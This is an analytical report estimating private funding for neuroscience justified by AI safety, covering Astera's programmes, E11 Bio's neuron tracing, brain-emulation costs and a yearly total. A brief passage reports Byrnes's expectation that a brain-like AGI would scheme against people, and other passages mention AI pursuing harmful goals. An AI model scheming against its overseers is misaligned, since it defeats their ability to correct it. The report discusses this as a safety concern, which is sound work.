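Tsao's programme starts from the hypothesis that the brain has a compositional code, which combines a limited set of basic units according to rules, much as a speaker combines words according to grammar. For example, if an animal's brain used one set of activity patterns for objects and another for places, it could represent 100 objects in any of 50 places with 150 patterns, rather than the 5,000 it would need with a separate pattern for every combination. It could also represent an apple in a place where the animal had never seen one.

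The researchers first have to record from many neurons while animals see and do many different things. According to Forbes, they plan to fit mice with small brain-computer interfaces and record their brain activity as they navigate mazes, to build a library that matches brain states to perceptions and actions. Astera also intends to work with monkeys and people. One of its scientists, Wim Vanduffel, is building an atlas of the macaque brain to show where to record and what each region represents.

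The recordings should then help the team work out the units and the rules. Astera's *Neuro* emphasises how the brain separates what an object is from where it is, and how it tracks the object as it moves. Astera believes that this ability underlies all conscious experience and that abstract thought reuses the same machinery.

Next, the researchers would write patterns into the brain to test the code. One of their tools is holographic optogenetics, which involves giving neurons a light-sensitive protein, then projecting a pattern of light that makes only the chosen cells fire. In a simple version of the test, they might work out the patterns for "apple" and "on the left" separately, trigger both in a monkey looking at a blank screen, and see whether the monkey responds as it would to a real apple on the left.

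This is a more demanding test than predicting recordings, as Enigma's digital twins do, because a model can predict activity well without showing which parts of it the brain uses. Producing a new perception on demand would give researchers much better evidence that they understand the code. However, the monkey's response would show only that the pattern guided its behaviour. It would leave open whether the monkey consciously saw an apple, which is the question that interests Astera most.

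Finally, George's team would use the findings in AI systems. It is especially interested in world models, internal simulations that an AI system uses to predict events and plan. The team also wants AI systems to keep learning as their surroundings change, and to work out which of many earlier actions led to a rare reward. It measures progress on tasks that people still do much better than AI. The AI work is also meant to test the neuroscience, because a brain-inspired model that fails in realistic situations would cast doubt on the neuroscientists' theory.

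George had earlier used ideas about the brain at Vicarious to build software that solved text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots, after learning from relatively few examples. Tsao's programme is at a much earlier stage. The latest news on Astera's current web page for the programme, *Understanding and engineering consciousness*, consists of announcements and an essay, with no experimental results.

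### The stated reasons for each programme

The two announcements give quite different reasons for spending the money.

| | Neuroscience, December 2025 | AI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To learn "how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition, and intelligent behavior" | To speed up "the development of safe, efficient and aligned AGI" |
| Problem with current AI | Industry explores only a narrow range of designs | AI plans and generalises poorly, needs too much data, and is hard to align and interpret |
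| Hoped-for safety benefit | AI "naturally aligned with human cognition" | AI "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive" |
| Other benefits | A theory of consciousness, and treatments such as artificial vision for blind people | More efficient AI that learns continuously |

AI that is "naturally aligned with human cognition" would not necessarily be safe. A machine could think as people do and still pursue harmful goals, as some people do. In the AI announcement, McCaleb is more specific about the dangers. He writes that nobody knows how to keep an AI system's goals aligned with human values in circumstances it wasn't trained for, or how to interpret its decisions reliably. He lists these problems after several gaps in AI's abilities, including poor long-range planning, though AI agents have since become much better at long tasks.

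Elsewhere, Astera puts less emphasis on safety. *Neuro-AI*, the web page for George's division, argues for brain-inspired AI mainly because the brain is efficient, and doesn't mention safety. Astera's job advertisement *Research Scientist/Engineer* requires deep learning skills and a passion for the brain's computational principles, but not an interest in safety. The stated purpose of Tsao's programme is now to understand and engineer consciousness. Its web page also mentions treating brain disorders and the question of whether an AI system could be conscious, but no longer mentions the hope of aligned AI.

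Astera's overview, *Neuro & AGI*, ties both programmes more closely to the risks of AI. It warns of "a real risk that it could destroy what humans care about" and presents neuroscience, brain-inspired AI and AI safety as complementary efforts to prepare people for a world of very capable machines. McCaleb had argued along these lines in his 2023 essay *We have to Upgrade*, concluding that people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent themselves. In his view, they need to stay in control of AI long enough to enhance their own minds, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces.

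This would give Astera a safety reason, though not a strong one, to develop tools that write to the brain. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, replied that enhanced people could not keep up with AI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving rapidly while human brains stayed much the same. Enhancement would therefore have to help early, for example by making people better at aligning the first AGI, and Shulman doubted that the available methods would do much before AGI arrived.

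Safety is one of the AI programme's main stated aims, along with efficiency and greater ability. Astera has published no safety criterion for choosing projects and no rule that restricts the money to safety.

Tsao's programme only just counts as mixed-purpose. Its announcement presents better AI as a possible result of the research, which on its own would make the programme general neuroscience. However, McCaleb later made Tsao's research part of his plan for safe AGI, and the overview links it to the dangers of AI. A wide total should list the $600 million separately for readers who disagree with this classification. A narrow total should exclude the $1.6 billion, except for any part that pays for Astera's dedicated safety work.

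### Whether a brain-like AI would be easier to understand

McCaleb told Forbes that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system that works more like the human brain than one that is "this kind of abstract mathematical thing that ends up being very alien". George also hopes that brain-inspired designs will be more transparent and easier to control.

Tsao's work on vision lends this some support. It found that the brain represents an object's identity with an orderly geometric code. If an AI system likewise had distinct symbols for objects and for the relations between them, an engineer could check what it believed about each one more easily than by searching for the same belief in the tangled activity of a language model.

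But neuroscientists don't yet understand the brain well, so copying it would not automatically produce a machine that people understand. People can usually make sense of one another without examining neurons, because they have similar needs, feelings and experiences. A machine that learned as the cortex does but had different motives might be about as alien as a language model.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at Astera, agrees with McCaleb and George that language models will probably stall before they reach AGI and that something closer to the brain will eventually succeed. But in his review of the year, *My AGI safety research* (2025), he also expects a brain-like AGI to scheme against people unless someone invents techniques to prevent it.

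Byrnes reasons that programmers will have to write a reward function for such a system and won't know what to put in it. While the system is weak, they can try something obvious, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. Once it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they can no longer learn from failure this way. A transparent design might help them notice a bad motive sooner, but they still would not know which reward function produces a good one.

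### The risk of speeding up AI

If Tsao and George succeed, other developers could use their findings to build more powerful AI without making it safer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out this objection. It accepts that a complete emulation of a person might help humanity survive advanced AI, but argues that researchers would have to understand parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole one. AI companies will be the first to use these partial findings if they are powerful, and if they are not, the project still has a long way to go. On this argument, the research does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects never get that far.

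The objection applies even more directly to Astera's AI programme. An emulation project could at least produce a mind with human values, whereas George's team wants the brain's useful algorithms for their own sake. Ordinary neuroscience is less of a concern, according to the post, because it is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous algorithms soon, and mapping the brain's wiring may even be helpful. Tsao's research would be less of a concern on its own, but Astera has set up a division next to it to turn the results into AI.

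Michael Nielsen, a research fellow at Astera, raised a broader concern in a talk there four weeks before the AI announcement. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and harm. He adds that much alignment research speeds up AI, because customers want systems that do as they ask. By this reasoning, even a brain-like AI that was easy to control could make matters worse, since it would spread quickly and help people discover dangerous technologies. He did not aim the argument at George's programme, and he hopes that Astera can contribute "in a healthy way".

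Companies would be interested in Astera's findings. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), Flourish has raised $500 million from investors including Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm. It is reverse-engineering neurons in the hope of running AI on about as much power as a laptop uses. Flourish could adopt a more efficient learning method from Astera and ignore any accompanying safety advice.

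Astera's publication policy makes this easier. The institute promises to release everything it funds. Tsao's programme plans to share data, code, methods and technology as they become available, and would be "delighted" if others built on its ideas. McCaleb argues that spreading work across the field serves progress on AGI better than secrecy does. Openness lets outside researchers check Astera's results and look for dangers, but Astera cannot take back a powerful algorithm after publishing it.

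Astera answers part of the objection in *AI Safety*. It says it continually assesses possible harms and considers the implications before releasing code or results. It argues that some routes to advanced AI are probably safer than others, so learning that a brain-like approach is much more or less risky could guide the whole field. It also considers a better understanding of intelligence essential for monitoring and controlling AI.

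The promise to assess harms is hard to reconcile with the promise to publish everything, and Astera doesn't explain who would decide to withhold a result or on what grounds. The argument about safer routes is better but has a similar weakness. Researchers may have to build much of a brain-like design to show that it is dangerous, and a warning might not deter a company that wanted the design's abilities.

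Astera could fairly add that Flourish and others will pursue brain-inspired AI anyway. A non-profit that doesn't need to impress investors has more freedom to study the risks, and a team of 30 won't change the pace of AI much unless it finds something that others have missed, which it may not. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo traces how neuroscience and AI have grown apart, which suggests that a discovery about the brain no longer leads quickly to better AI.

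The evidence so far slightly favours the critics. Training AI models on brain scans has mainly improved the models' abilities, and some of Enigma's researchers have already moved into business at Metamorphic. But the programme's effect depends heavily on whether McCaleb is right about language models. If they reach AGI without help from neuroscience, Astera's findings will probably come too late to do much good or harm. The programme would be most valuable, and also most dangerous, if language models stall, because Astera might then supply what they lack.

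### Astera's support for Steven Byrnes

Astera's clearest case of safety-first funding is its support for Byrnes, whose theory of how the brain's innate drives shape human values appears in the 2024 roadmap. Byrnes thanks McCaleb and Astera for supporting his research since August 2022, and he is one of three fellows the institute currently lists. Astera typically supports its fellows for several years and gives them as much freedom as possible. It doesn't require them to work on safety, but Byrnes's main project is to make brain-like AGI safe, so his fellowship resembles an unrestricted gift to an institute that does only safety work.

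Neither Byrnes nor Astera gives the amount, but tax returns suggest an upper limit. US private foundations must list their five highest-paid employees apart from officers, and Byrnes isn't on ProPublica's lists for Astera from 2022 to 2024. The lowest salary on the 2024 list was $205,831. If Byrnes is an employee, he earned no more than that in 2024, and the same salary from August 2022 to the end of 2026 would total roughly $900,000 before benefits. The estimate is rough because his pay may have risen since 2024, and the limit doesn't apply if Astera pays him in some other way. A year at that salary would be about 0.2% of the AI commitment's average annual funding.

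Astera describes Simplex, a research group, as its largest safety effort, but again doesn't say how much it gives the group. Simplex is developing a theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information, and building tools to find this structure in the most advanced AI models. It has only begun to connect this work to neuroscience, so for now its funding counts as interpretability.

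Byrnes's work has also moved away from neuroscience. In 2024 he concentrated on the neuroscience of human social instincts and proposed a circuit that could produce both compassion and spite. In 2025 he decided that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns and began applying what he had learned to alignment, which he found much harder. A strict count of brain research might therefore include only the earlier years of his fellowship.

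One of Byrnes's two main ideas for aligning a brain-like AGI is to give it something like human social instincts. He now thinks both ideas have severe and possibly unsolvable problems. His biggest worry about social instincts is that they may produce kindness only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power. An AGI might think much faster and have far more power than any person, and Byrnes doubts that engineers could recreate the conditions that keep human instincts in check. At the end of 2025 he still didn't know what an AGI with such instincts would do, and he planned to work on this in 2026.

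## Brain mapping and brain emulation justified by AI safety

Steven Byrnes has largely moved on from neuroscience, but his theory of where human motives come from still supports one of the two main safety arguments for mapping brains. According to this argument, a connectome could reveal the circuits that make mammals sociable, and AI developers could reward their systems for similar things. The other argument is that a faithful copy of a human brain would be a human-like intelligence, which people might understand and trust more easily than an artificial one. The first argument could succeed even if nobody ever copies a brain, but the two are easily confused because an emulation also requires a connectome.

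### The steps each argument needs

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a policy proposal to the US Congress by Marblestone and Payne, argues that training AI systems on people's ratings shapes outward behaviour but not hidden goals, much as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative. It proposes that AI developers learn from the deep-brain circuits that steer mammals towards bonding, parenting and play. Scientists have not fully mapped these circuits in any mammal, and their cubic-millimetre maps of cortex do not include them.

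To use a brain map to make AI safer, researchers would have to chart the hypothalamus and brainstem, find the cell groups behind social behaviour, work out how those cells calculate a reward, and adapt the calculation to a machine. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, expects a map to help most with finding the right cells. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, someone who appears to be Byrnes writes that the brain's innate drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A connectome could show which groups to study first, though researchers would still need to do those studies.

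Byrnes also thinks a connectome would do little to make AI more capable. A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much as a model's weights do, and gives only indirect evidence of how the animal learned it.

The weakest step is adapting the calculation to a machine, which Byrnes had not solved by the end of 2025. The circuits that make a vole bond with its mate respond to bodily cues, and a language model has no obvious equivalent.

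The emulation argument depends on much greater advances in neuroscience. Researchers would have to scan a whole human brain, learn how its neurons respond and change, run the result on a computer, and check that it thinks like a person. Learning how neurons change is the hardest scientific problem, because a scan destroys the brain and captures it at only one moment. Researchers would also have to finish before advanced AI arrived by another route, which may be even harder.

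### How E11 Bio traces neurons

E11 Bio works on the step that both arguments share. The organization dates to 2021 and is based in Alameda, California (Convergent Research, *E11 Bio*). Its head, Andrew Payne, co-wrote the proposal to Congress. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) calls E11 philanthropically funded but doesn't name the donors, one of which is Amaranth. The roadmap's reasons for mapping the mouse brain include treating brain disorders, simulating brain circuits, and building more powerful and safer AI.

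E11 is trying to solve the problem of neuron tracing. In standard connectomics, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to follow each neuron from one image to the next. The software often splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan et al., 2025) reports that one landmark study of about 1,500 mouse neurons needed more than a million manual corrections, or around 700 per neuron.

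E11's method, PRISM, gives neurons labels that software can read:

1. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 proteins. Every infected neuron makes a random subset of the proteins, usually three to six. With 18 proteins that can each be present or absent, there are 2^18 − 1 = 262,143 possible combinations, or barcodes.
2. They embed slices of the brain in a gel that swells to five times its original size. A light microscope can then show details about 35 nanometres across, which is small enough to make out synapses, the junctions between neurons.
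3. They stain the tissue with antibodies for up to six targets, photograph it and wash the antibodies out. Seven rounds of this reveal the 18 barcode proteins and five proteins found at synapses.
4. Software traces the neurons by shape and barcode together, then looks for fragments that it should join up.

The barcode helps because the proteins spread throughout the cell. If a damaged slice interrupts a nerve fibre, and nearby fragments on either side of the damage both contain proteins 2, 7 and 11, they probably belong to the same neuron. Software that relied on shape alone might be unable to connect them.

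In a pilot study of the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, 80% of the cells had a barcode that no other cell in the sample shared. Using barcodes during tracing quadrupled how far the software could follow a neuron before making a mistake. Using them again to rejoin fragments doubled that distance, for an eightfold gain overall. The team also detected about 9 million synapses and could assign them to particular neurons.

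The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that carry barcodes, and the comparison is with light-microscope images without barcodes, not with electron microscopy. The sample measured only 10 million cubic micrometres (0.01 cubic millimetres), and a mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger. In December 2024, Payne hoped to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year and to finish a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. At that rate, it would take nearly five years to get from the pilot's volume to that of a mouse brain.

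Mapping every neuron in a mouse brain will require more barcodes. Payne and colleagues estimate that the pilot mouse's brain contained about 100,000 different ones. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so if all of them were labelled, about 700 would share each barcode. When neighbouring neurons share a barcode, the software can mistakenly join them, which already caused some errors in the pilot. Distant neurons can share a barcode without this problem because the software compares only nearby fragments.

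### Why a mouse connectome costs billions

Wellcome, a British medical research charity, estimated in 2023 the cost of mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopy. The table uses Payne's version of its figures and applies the savings Payne expects from PRISM.

| Step | Electron microscopy | Expected saving | Cost with the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10-fold | $30 million |
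| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by software | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | Nearly all of it | Unknown |
| Total | $8.1–22.1 billion | | $38–110 million, plus any proofreading |

Proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the original total cost. Even if imaging and software were free, a mouse connectome would cost at least $7 billion.

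A rough calculation gives a similar figure. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, experts working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At 3.5 hours each, correcting 70 million mouse neurons would take 245 million hours and, at $30 an hour, cost about $7.4 billion.

Marblestone and Payne expect the price of a mouse connectome to fall to around $30 million, which is possible only if almost no proofreading is needed. E11's pilot improved tracing eightfold, which falls well short of that. If this gain also cut proofreading work eightfold, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to $0.9–2.6 billion, at least 29 times the expected price of the whole project. An eightfold cut is a generous assumption, because E11 measured its gain against poorer images than Wellcome had in mind.

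Storage is another obstacle. Payne notes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. A $30 million project would have to compress the data as they came off the microscopes and discard most of the raw images, so nobody could reanalyze those images later with better software.

Past costs per neuron also make $30 million look low for a first mouse connectome. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion, and a $30 million budget allows only about 43 cents per neuron. A summary of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a mouse connectome at about $70 million. The summary lists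 a first mouse connectome among projects that need $100 million or more.

The $30 million figure makes more sense as an average over several brains. Microscopes and software are expensive to develop but reusable, and Payne thinks later connectomes could cost tens of millions of dollars each, perhaps as little as $10 million. A donor who wants to fund only the first connectome would probably need to budget at least $100 million.

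### A federal plan to map five brains

Marblestone and Payne want Congress to pay for five connectomes through a new focused research organization, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative. The National Science Foundation would receive an extra $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in total. About $50 million would buy microscopes, robots and data storage. The other $100 million would cover staff, supplies, cloud computing and data upkeep.

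The plan calls for five species but lists only four, because two of the five brains would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. Circuits shared by all five brains might be basic to mammalian motivation, and differences between the brains' circuits might explain why voles are monogamous.

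| Year | Planned milestones |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes, test the preparation of tissue, and release images of 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
| 2 | Finish the male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters marked |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Add three more species and invite alignment researchers to a public search for steering circuits |
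| 5 | Complete the datasets, open the facility to outside users, and plan further work with federal agencies |

The schedule is very fast. The images due in the first year would cover 1,000 times the volume of E11's pilot, and the mouse brain due a year later is another 50 times larger. At E11's own target of tenfold growth per year, these two steps would take almost five years instead of two. The milestones also include no date for the female mouse.

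Recent work on flies suggests that comparing brains can be informative. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a complete connectome of the male fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investor's website, reports that 8,069 of 8,567 neuron types were the same in the male and a female mapped earlier. Only about 6% were therefore candidates for explaining sex differences in behaviour.

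Comparing mammals will be harder. Voles and mole-rats differ in far more than their social lives, and with only one animal of each species, researchers couldn't tell species differences from individual ones. Rodents and tree shrews also may not be a good guide to people. Byrnes would prefer human data, and worries that the innate drives behind human social life may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

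The proposal doesn't name any funder that has agreed to pay. If Congress adopted it, the $150 million would be public money, not philanthropy. Both authors have an interest in the outcome, since Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research and the plan would use technology from Payne's organization.

Marblestone and Payne argue that companies won't pay for an open connectome because no company could capture most of the benefit. But investors will pay for brain research they can turn into products. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the brain-inspired AI company is valued at $2.5 billion. The reported funding round would cover the five-brain plan more than three times over. But Flourish wants to build efficient AI, and has no obvious reason to map the circuits behind kindness or to publish its maps.

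### What brain emulation still lacks

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains, and at most 5,000 if related fields are counted. The Fieldcrest Foundation funded the report. Its five authors include Philip Shiu, a senior scientist at the emulation company Eon Systems, and Isaak Freeman, who has received a Foresight grant, so both have reason to want the field to grow.

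The report's main finding is that the field lacks data more than it lacks computers or algorithms. No method can yet record individual signals from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In mice, the best imaging covers about a million neurons in the cortex, out of some 70 million in the brain. The report predicts that connectomes will keep growing while recordings cover a shrinking share of each mapped brain. Researchers would then have to infer what a neuron does from its shape and molecules, and they don't yet know how.

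More recordings of the same kind wouldn't be enough, because very different models can produce the same activity. Scientists also need to switch particular neurons on and off and see what changes. Ideally, they would record activity in an animal's brain and then map that same brain. Such datasets are extremely rare, though Google Research has released a preliminary one for a young zebrafish.

Accurate internal workings matter for the safety argument because a model can imitate someone without thinking as they do. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would contain the memory or report that it had none. The same objection applies to lo-fi emulations, which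 Foresight has funded as a cheaper alternative. They may seem most like the person in the situations where their makers tested them.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* proposes starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish. It estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could succeed within a decade. The project would also help show which biological details matter, since nobody knows whether an emulation needs hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or the slow chemical signals that change how neurons behave. The summary suggests that a mouse emulation would cost $1 billion or more and a human one over $10 billion.

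The full report mentions alignment as one of several motives, after basic science and medicine. The summary, which includes a list of projects for potential funders, doesn't mention it.

A few non-profits support the field without running large laboratories. The Carboncopies Foundation promotes research on whole brain emulation and brings together the people who work on it. OpenWorm is an open-source project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. Both cost much less to run than a connectomics facility. The summary lists coordination and shared software among the recommended projects for donors with $100,000 to $1 million.

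### Eon's simulated fly

The most publicised recent result came from Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. In March 2026 it connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and searched for food. According to Nexithon Technologies, Eon combined four existing pieces of work: the connectome of a female fly, a model of brain activity that Shiu and others published in 2024, a virtual fly body, and software for simulating neurons.

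The brain model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron works like a leaky bucket that signals from other neurons fill or drain. When the level passes a threshold, the neuron fires and sends signals to other neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other. The connectome doesn't directly show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, so the modellers used machine-learning predictions.

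Eon did not train the brain model on fly behaviour, so any realistic behaviour it shows has to come mainly from the wiring. This is encouraging for connectomics because it suggests that a good map with very simple neurons can reproduce some of an animal's behaviour. Eon reported 91% accuracy.

However, that figure covers only a few behaviours. Eon had no scan of the fly's body, so it couldn't trace the neurons that drive the muscles. Its engineers had to work out which brain activity meant the fly intended to move, then link that activity to the virtual body. Some of the lifelike movement therefore comes from the body model and the engineers' choices.

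More importantly for AI safety, the simulated fly can't learn. Its connections have fixed strengths, so it can't form memories. An emulated person with the same limitation could answer a question but wouldn't remember it afterwards, and couldn't think through a hard problem over several days.

It is unclear who funds Eon's work. Byrnes noted in 2023 that the company was seeking funding and had two projects, one to measure a connectome and one to simulate it. He hoped the first would succeed and doubted the second. Because Eon is a company, its funding may be mostly investment rather than donations.

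### Whether emulation could arrive in time

Emulation can help with the arrival of advanced AI only if it comes early enough. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that it almost certainly won't. The author wrote the memo with an AI model's help and takes responsibility for the ideas, but says the model wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the cost estimates.

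Max Schons, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, has guessed that scientists might produce the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, though it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

AGI could speed up the remaining work, but it couldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. Done in sequence, these steps would take 7 to 20 months, even with billions of dollars of equipment, and AI systems could improve a great deal in that time.

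The first emulations would also be expensive. By the memo's estimate, running one would take about 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour. At up to five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

An emulation might not be trustworthy either. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all affect how people feel, learn or remember by changing the brain's chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person at first and then drift away from them, like someone on a drug that never wears off. People would need to watch it for a long time to notice. Researchers can already inspect the internals of AI models in detail, and they have much more practice at testing these models than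 at testing emulations.

The memo also estimates what a donor would get for $100 million spent before AGI arrives. It assumes that emulation matters only if governments first agree to halt AI development, because otherwise AI would simply overtake it. The money would then help by getting emulations ready before the halt broke down. If the halt has a constant monthly chance h of collapsing, emulation takes T months, and the money saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

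hΔe^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo takes T as 12 months and Δ as 0.3 months, which gives about 0.9%, then lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It assigns a 1% chance to a world where emulations are useful and such a halt exists, and assumes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying 0.003 by 0.01 by 0.1 gives three in a million.

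None of these inputs comes from data. Someone who thought a halt was ten times as likely would get a result ten times as large, but still only three in 100,000. The calculation also leaves out longer-term uses of emulation, such as helping people reflect on their values after the dangerous period has passed. The argument about timing is much stronger than the final number because it depends only on the widely shared expectation that AGI will come first.

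Few people have replied to the memo. Seth Herd agreed that emulation is a poor investment for reducing the risk from AGI. The philosopher Saad, who once thought that emulations might help with alignment, separately reached a similar view. The case for a faster timetable has received some attention. A notable example is *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion with Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, about one researcher's plan for rapid uploading.

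A comment on Byrnes's post suggests that an AI system might study an emulation to infer what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work. This avoids the objection about running costs but not the one about timing, because somebody must still build the emulation first. The memo adds that language models already contain detailed information about human values, and that researchers can ask living people.

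These objections are much weaker against the argument about social circuits. The memo accepts that neuroscience could produce insights into reward long before anybody completes an emulation. A donor can therefore reject emulation as a safety strategy and still fund a map of the hypothalamus.

### Whether partial results would help the wrong people

A half-finished emulation could also make AI more dangerous, as critics of Astera's programme have argued. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that the usual shortcut, training a neural network to replace parts of the brain that researchers can't measure, makes this worse. A network that works is easier to find than one that works as a human brain does, so each substitution is likely to make the system more capable and less human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually stop doing so.

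The 2026 memo predicts that this effect will be tiny. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2%, so the money would bring advanced AI less than a day closer for each year it is still away. But most of the danger lies in the unlikely case where a project discovers something important about how the brain learns, and an estimate based on average past contributions is of little use for assessing that case.

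Connectomics is harder to judge. The post's author thinks a project that only maps wiring may be helpful, but doesn't trust funders to recognise the safe projects. Earlier grant-makers also believed they were accepting a little extra AI progress in return for a lot of safety, and the author says they were often wrong. A commenter who appears to be Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to examine each project closely, not to reject them all. He argues that AGI can be built without knowing how the brain calculates its rewards, so AI companies have little reason to find out, and the work may never happen unless someone deliberately funds it.

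## The yearly total and its share of neuroscience spending

Private donors spend roughly $1.2 million a year on neuroscience that they choose mainly for its value to AI safety. Adding mixed-purpose money raises the total to about $86 million. This larger figure could plausibly be anywhere from $22 million to $173 million, because about 93% of it comes from the Astera Institute, whose latest tax return on ProPublica predates both of its big commitments.

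Both totals are for one year at roughly the 2025–26 rate of giving, because no single calendar year suits every funder. Foresight's largest announced budget was for 2025, Astera announced its AI commitment in February 2026, and Amaranth publishes only running totals.

### The estimate for each funder

All figures in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Low | Middle | High | Assumptions (low; middle; high) |
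|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight, neurotechnology | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | A seventh of the 2026 budget; a quarter of the bottom of the 2025 range; a quarter of the top |
| Astera, Byrnes's fellowship | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | None, half or all of a $206,000 salary pays for brain research |
| Safety-first total (narrow) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | |
| Amaranth | 3.0 | 5.0 | 11.7 | Enigma's $30 million over ten years; 30% of average yearly grants; half of recent yearly grants |
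| Astera, neuroscience | 10.9 | 30.0 | 60.0 | First year of steady growth; half the even rate; $600 million spent evenly |
| Astera, brain-inspired AI | 7.3 | 50.0 | 100.0 | The same, except that the low figure assumes a commitment of $400 million instead of $1 billion |
| Total with mixed-purpose money (wide) | 21.6 | 86.2 | 173.3 | |

If the Foresight Institute's budget is split equally among its funding areas, neurotechnology gets $1.1–1.4 million for 2025 and about $430,000 for 2026. *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), which contains Foresight's rules for the 2025 grants, lists how much a proposal could reduce existential risk from AI as the first criterion for every proposal, so the whole amount counts as safety-first.

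Neurotechnology probably received slightly more than an equal share in 2026, because Foresight Institute gave smaller grants for longevity and nanotechnology than for areas closer to AI safety. If those two areas had received nothing, an equal split among the other five would have been $600,000 each. Foresight also exempted longevity and nanotechnology from its AI safety criteria but kept the criteria for neurotechnology, so neurotechnology grants under these rules still belong in the narrow total. The later round, which closed in October, is mixed-purpose, but moving it would change the narrow total by a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

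The middle figure may be too high, because Foresight cut back its neurotechnology call during 2025 and a quarter of its 2024 AI safety spending was only $380,000.

Amaranth's row relies on guesses about the timing and purpose of its grants. The foundation reports nearly $100 million in grants since 2021, or about $16.7 million a year over six years. Only the Enigma Project's $30 million, about 30% of the total, has a clear safety rationale, so the middle estimate is 30% of $16.7 million, or about $5 million a year. The low estimate spreads the same $30 million over ten years.

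The high estimate allows for a probable increase in Amaranth's yearly giving. In a passage reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *The Amaranth Foundation on Bottlenecks in Aging Research*, the foundation said it had directed over $30 million in 2021–2023. *Why care about human longevity*, an essay by a bioethicist on its staff, gives the same sum for longevity and neuroscience together. That leaves about $70 million for 2024–2026, or $23.3 million a year. Enigma's gift would be 43% of the $70 million if Amaranth paid all of it in those three years. Rounding that share up to half, to allow for borderline grants such as E11 Bio's, gives $11.7 million a year.

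The simplest way to estimate Astera's yearly spending is to divide each commitment by ten, which gives $60 million for neuroscience and $100 million for AI. These are high estimates, because a new programme rarely spends a tenth of its money in its first year, and Astera first has to hire people and equip laboratories.

If spending instead grew by the same amount every year, the ten years' spending could be in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. These add up to 55, so the first year would get 1/55 of the money, which is $10.9 million for the $600 million neuroscience programme. The low figure for AI also assumes that the $1 billion includes the $600 million, which is one possible reading of McCaleb's announcement. The remaining $400 million would then provide $7.3 million in the first year.

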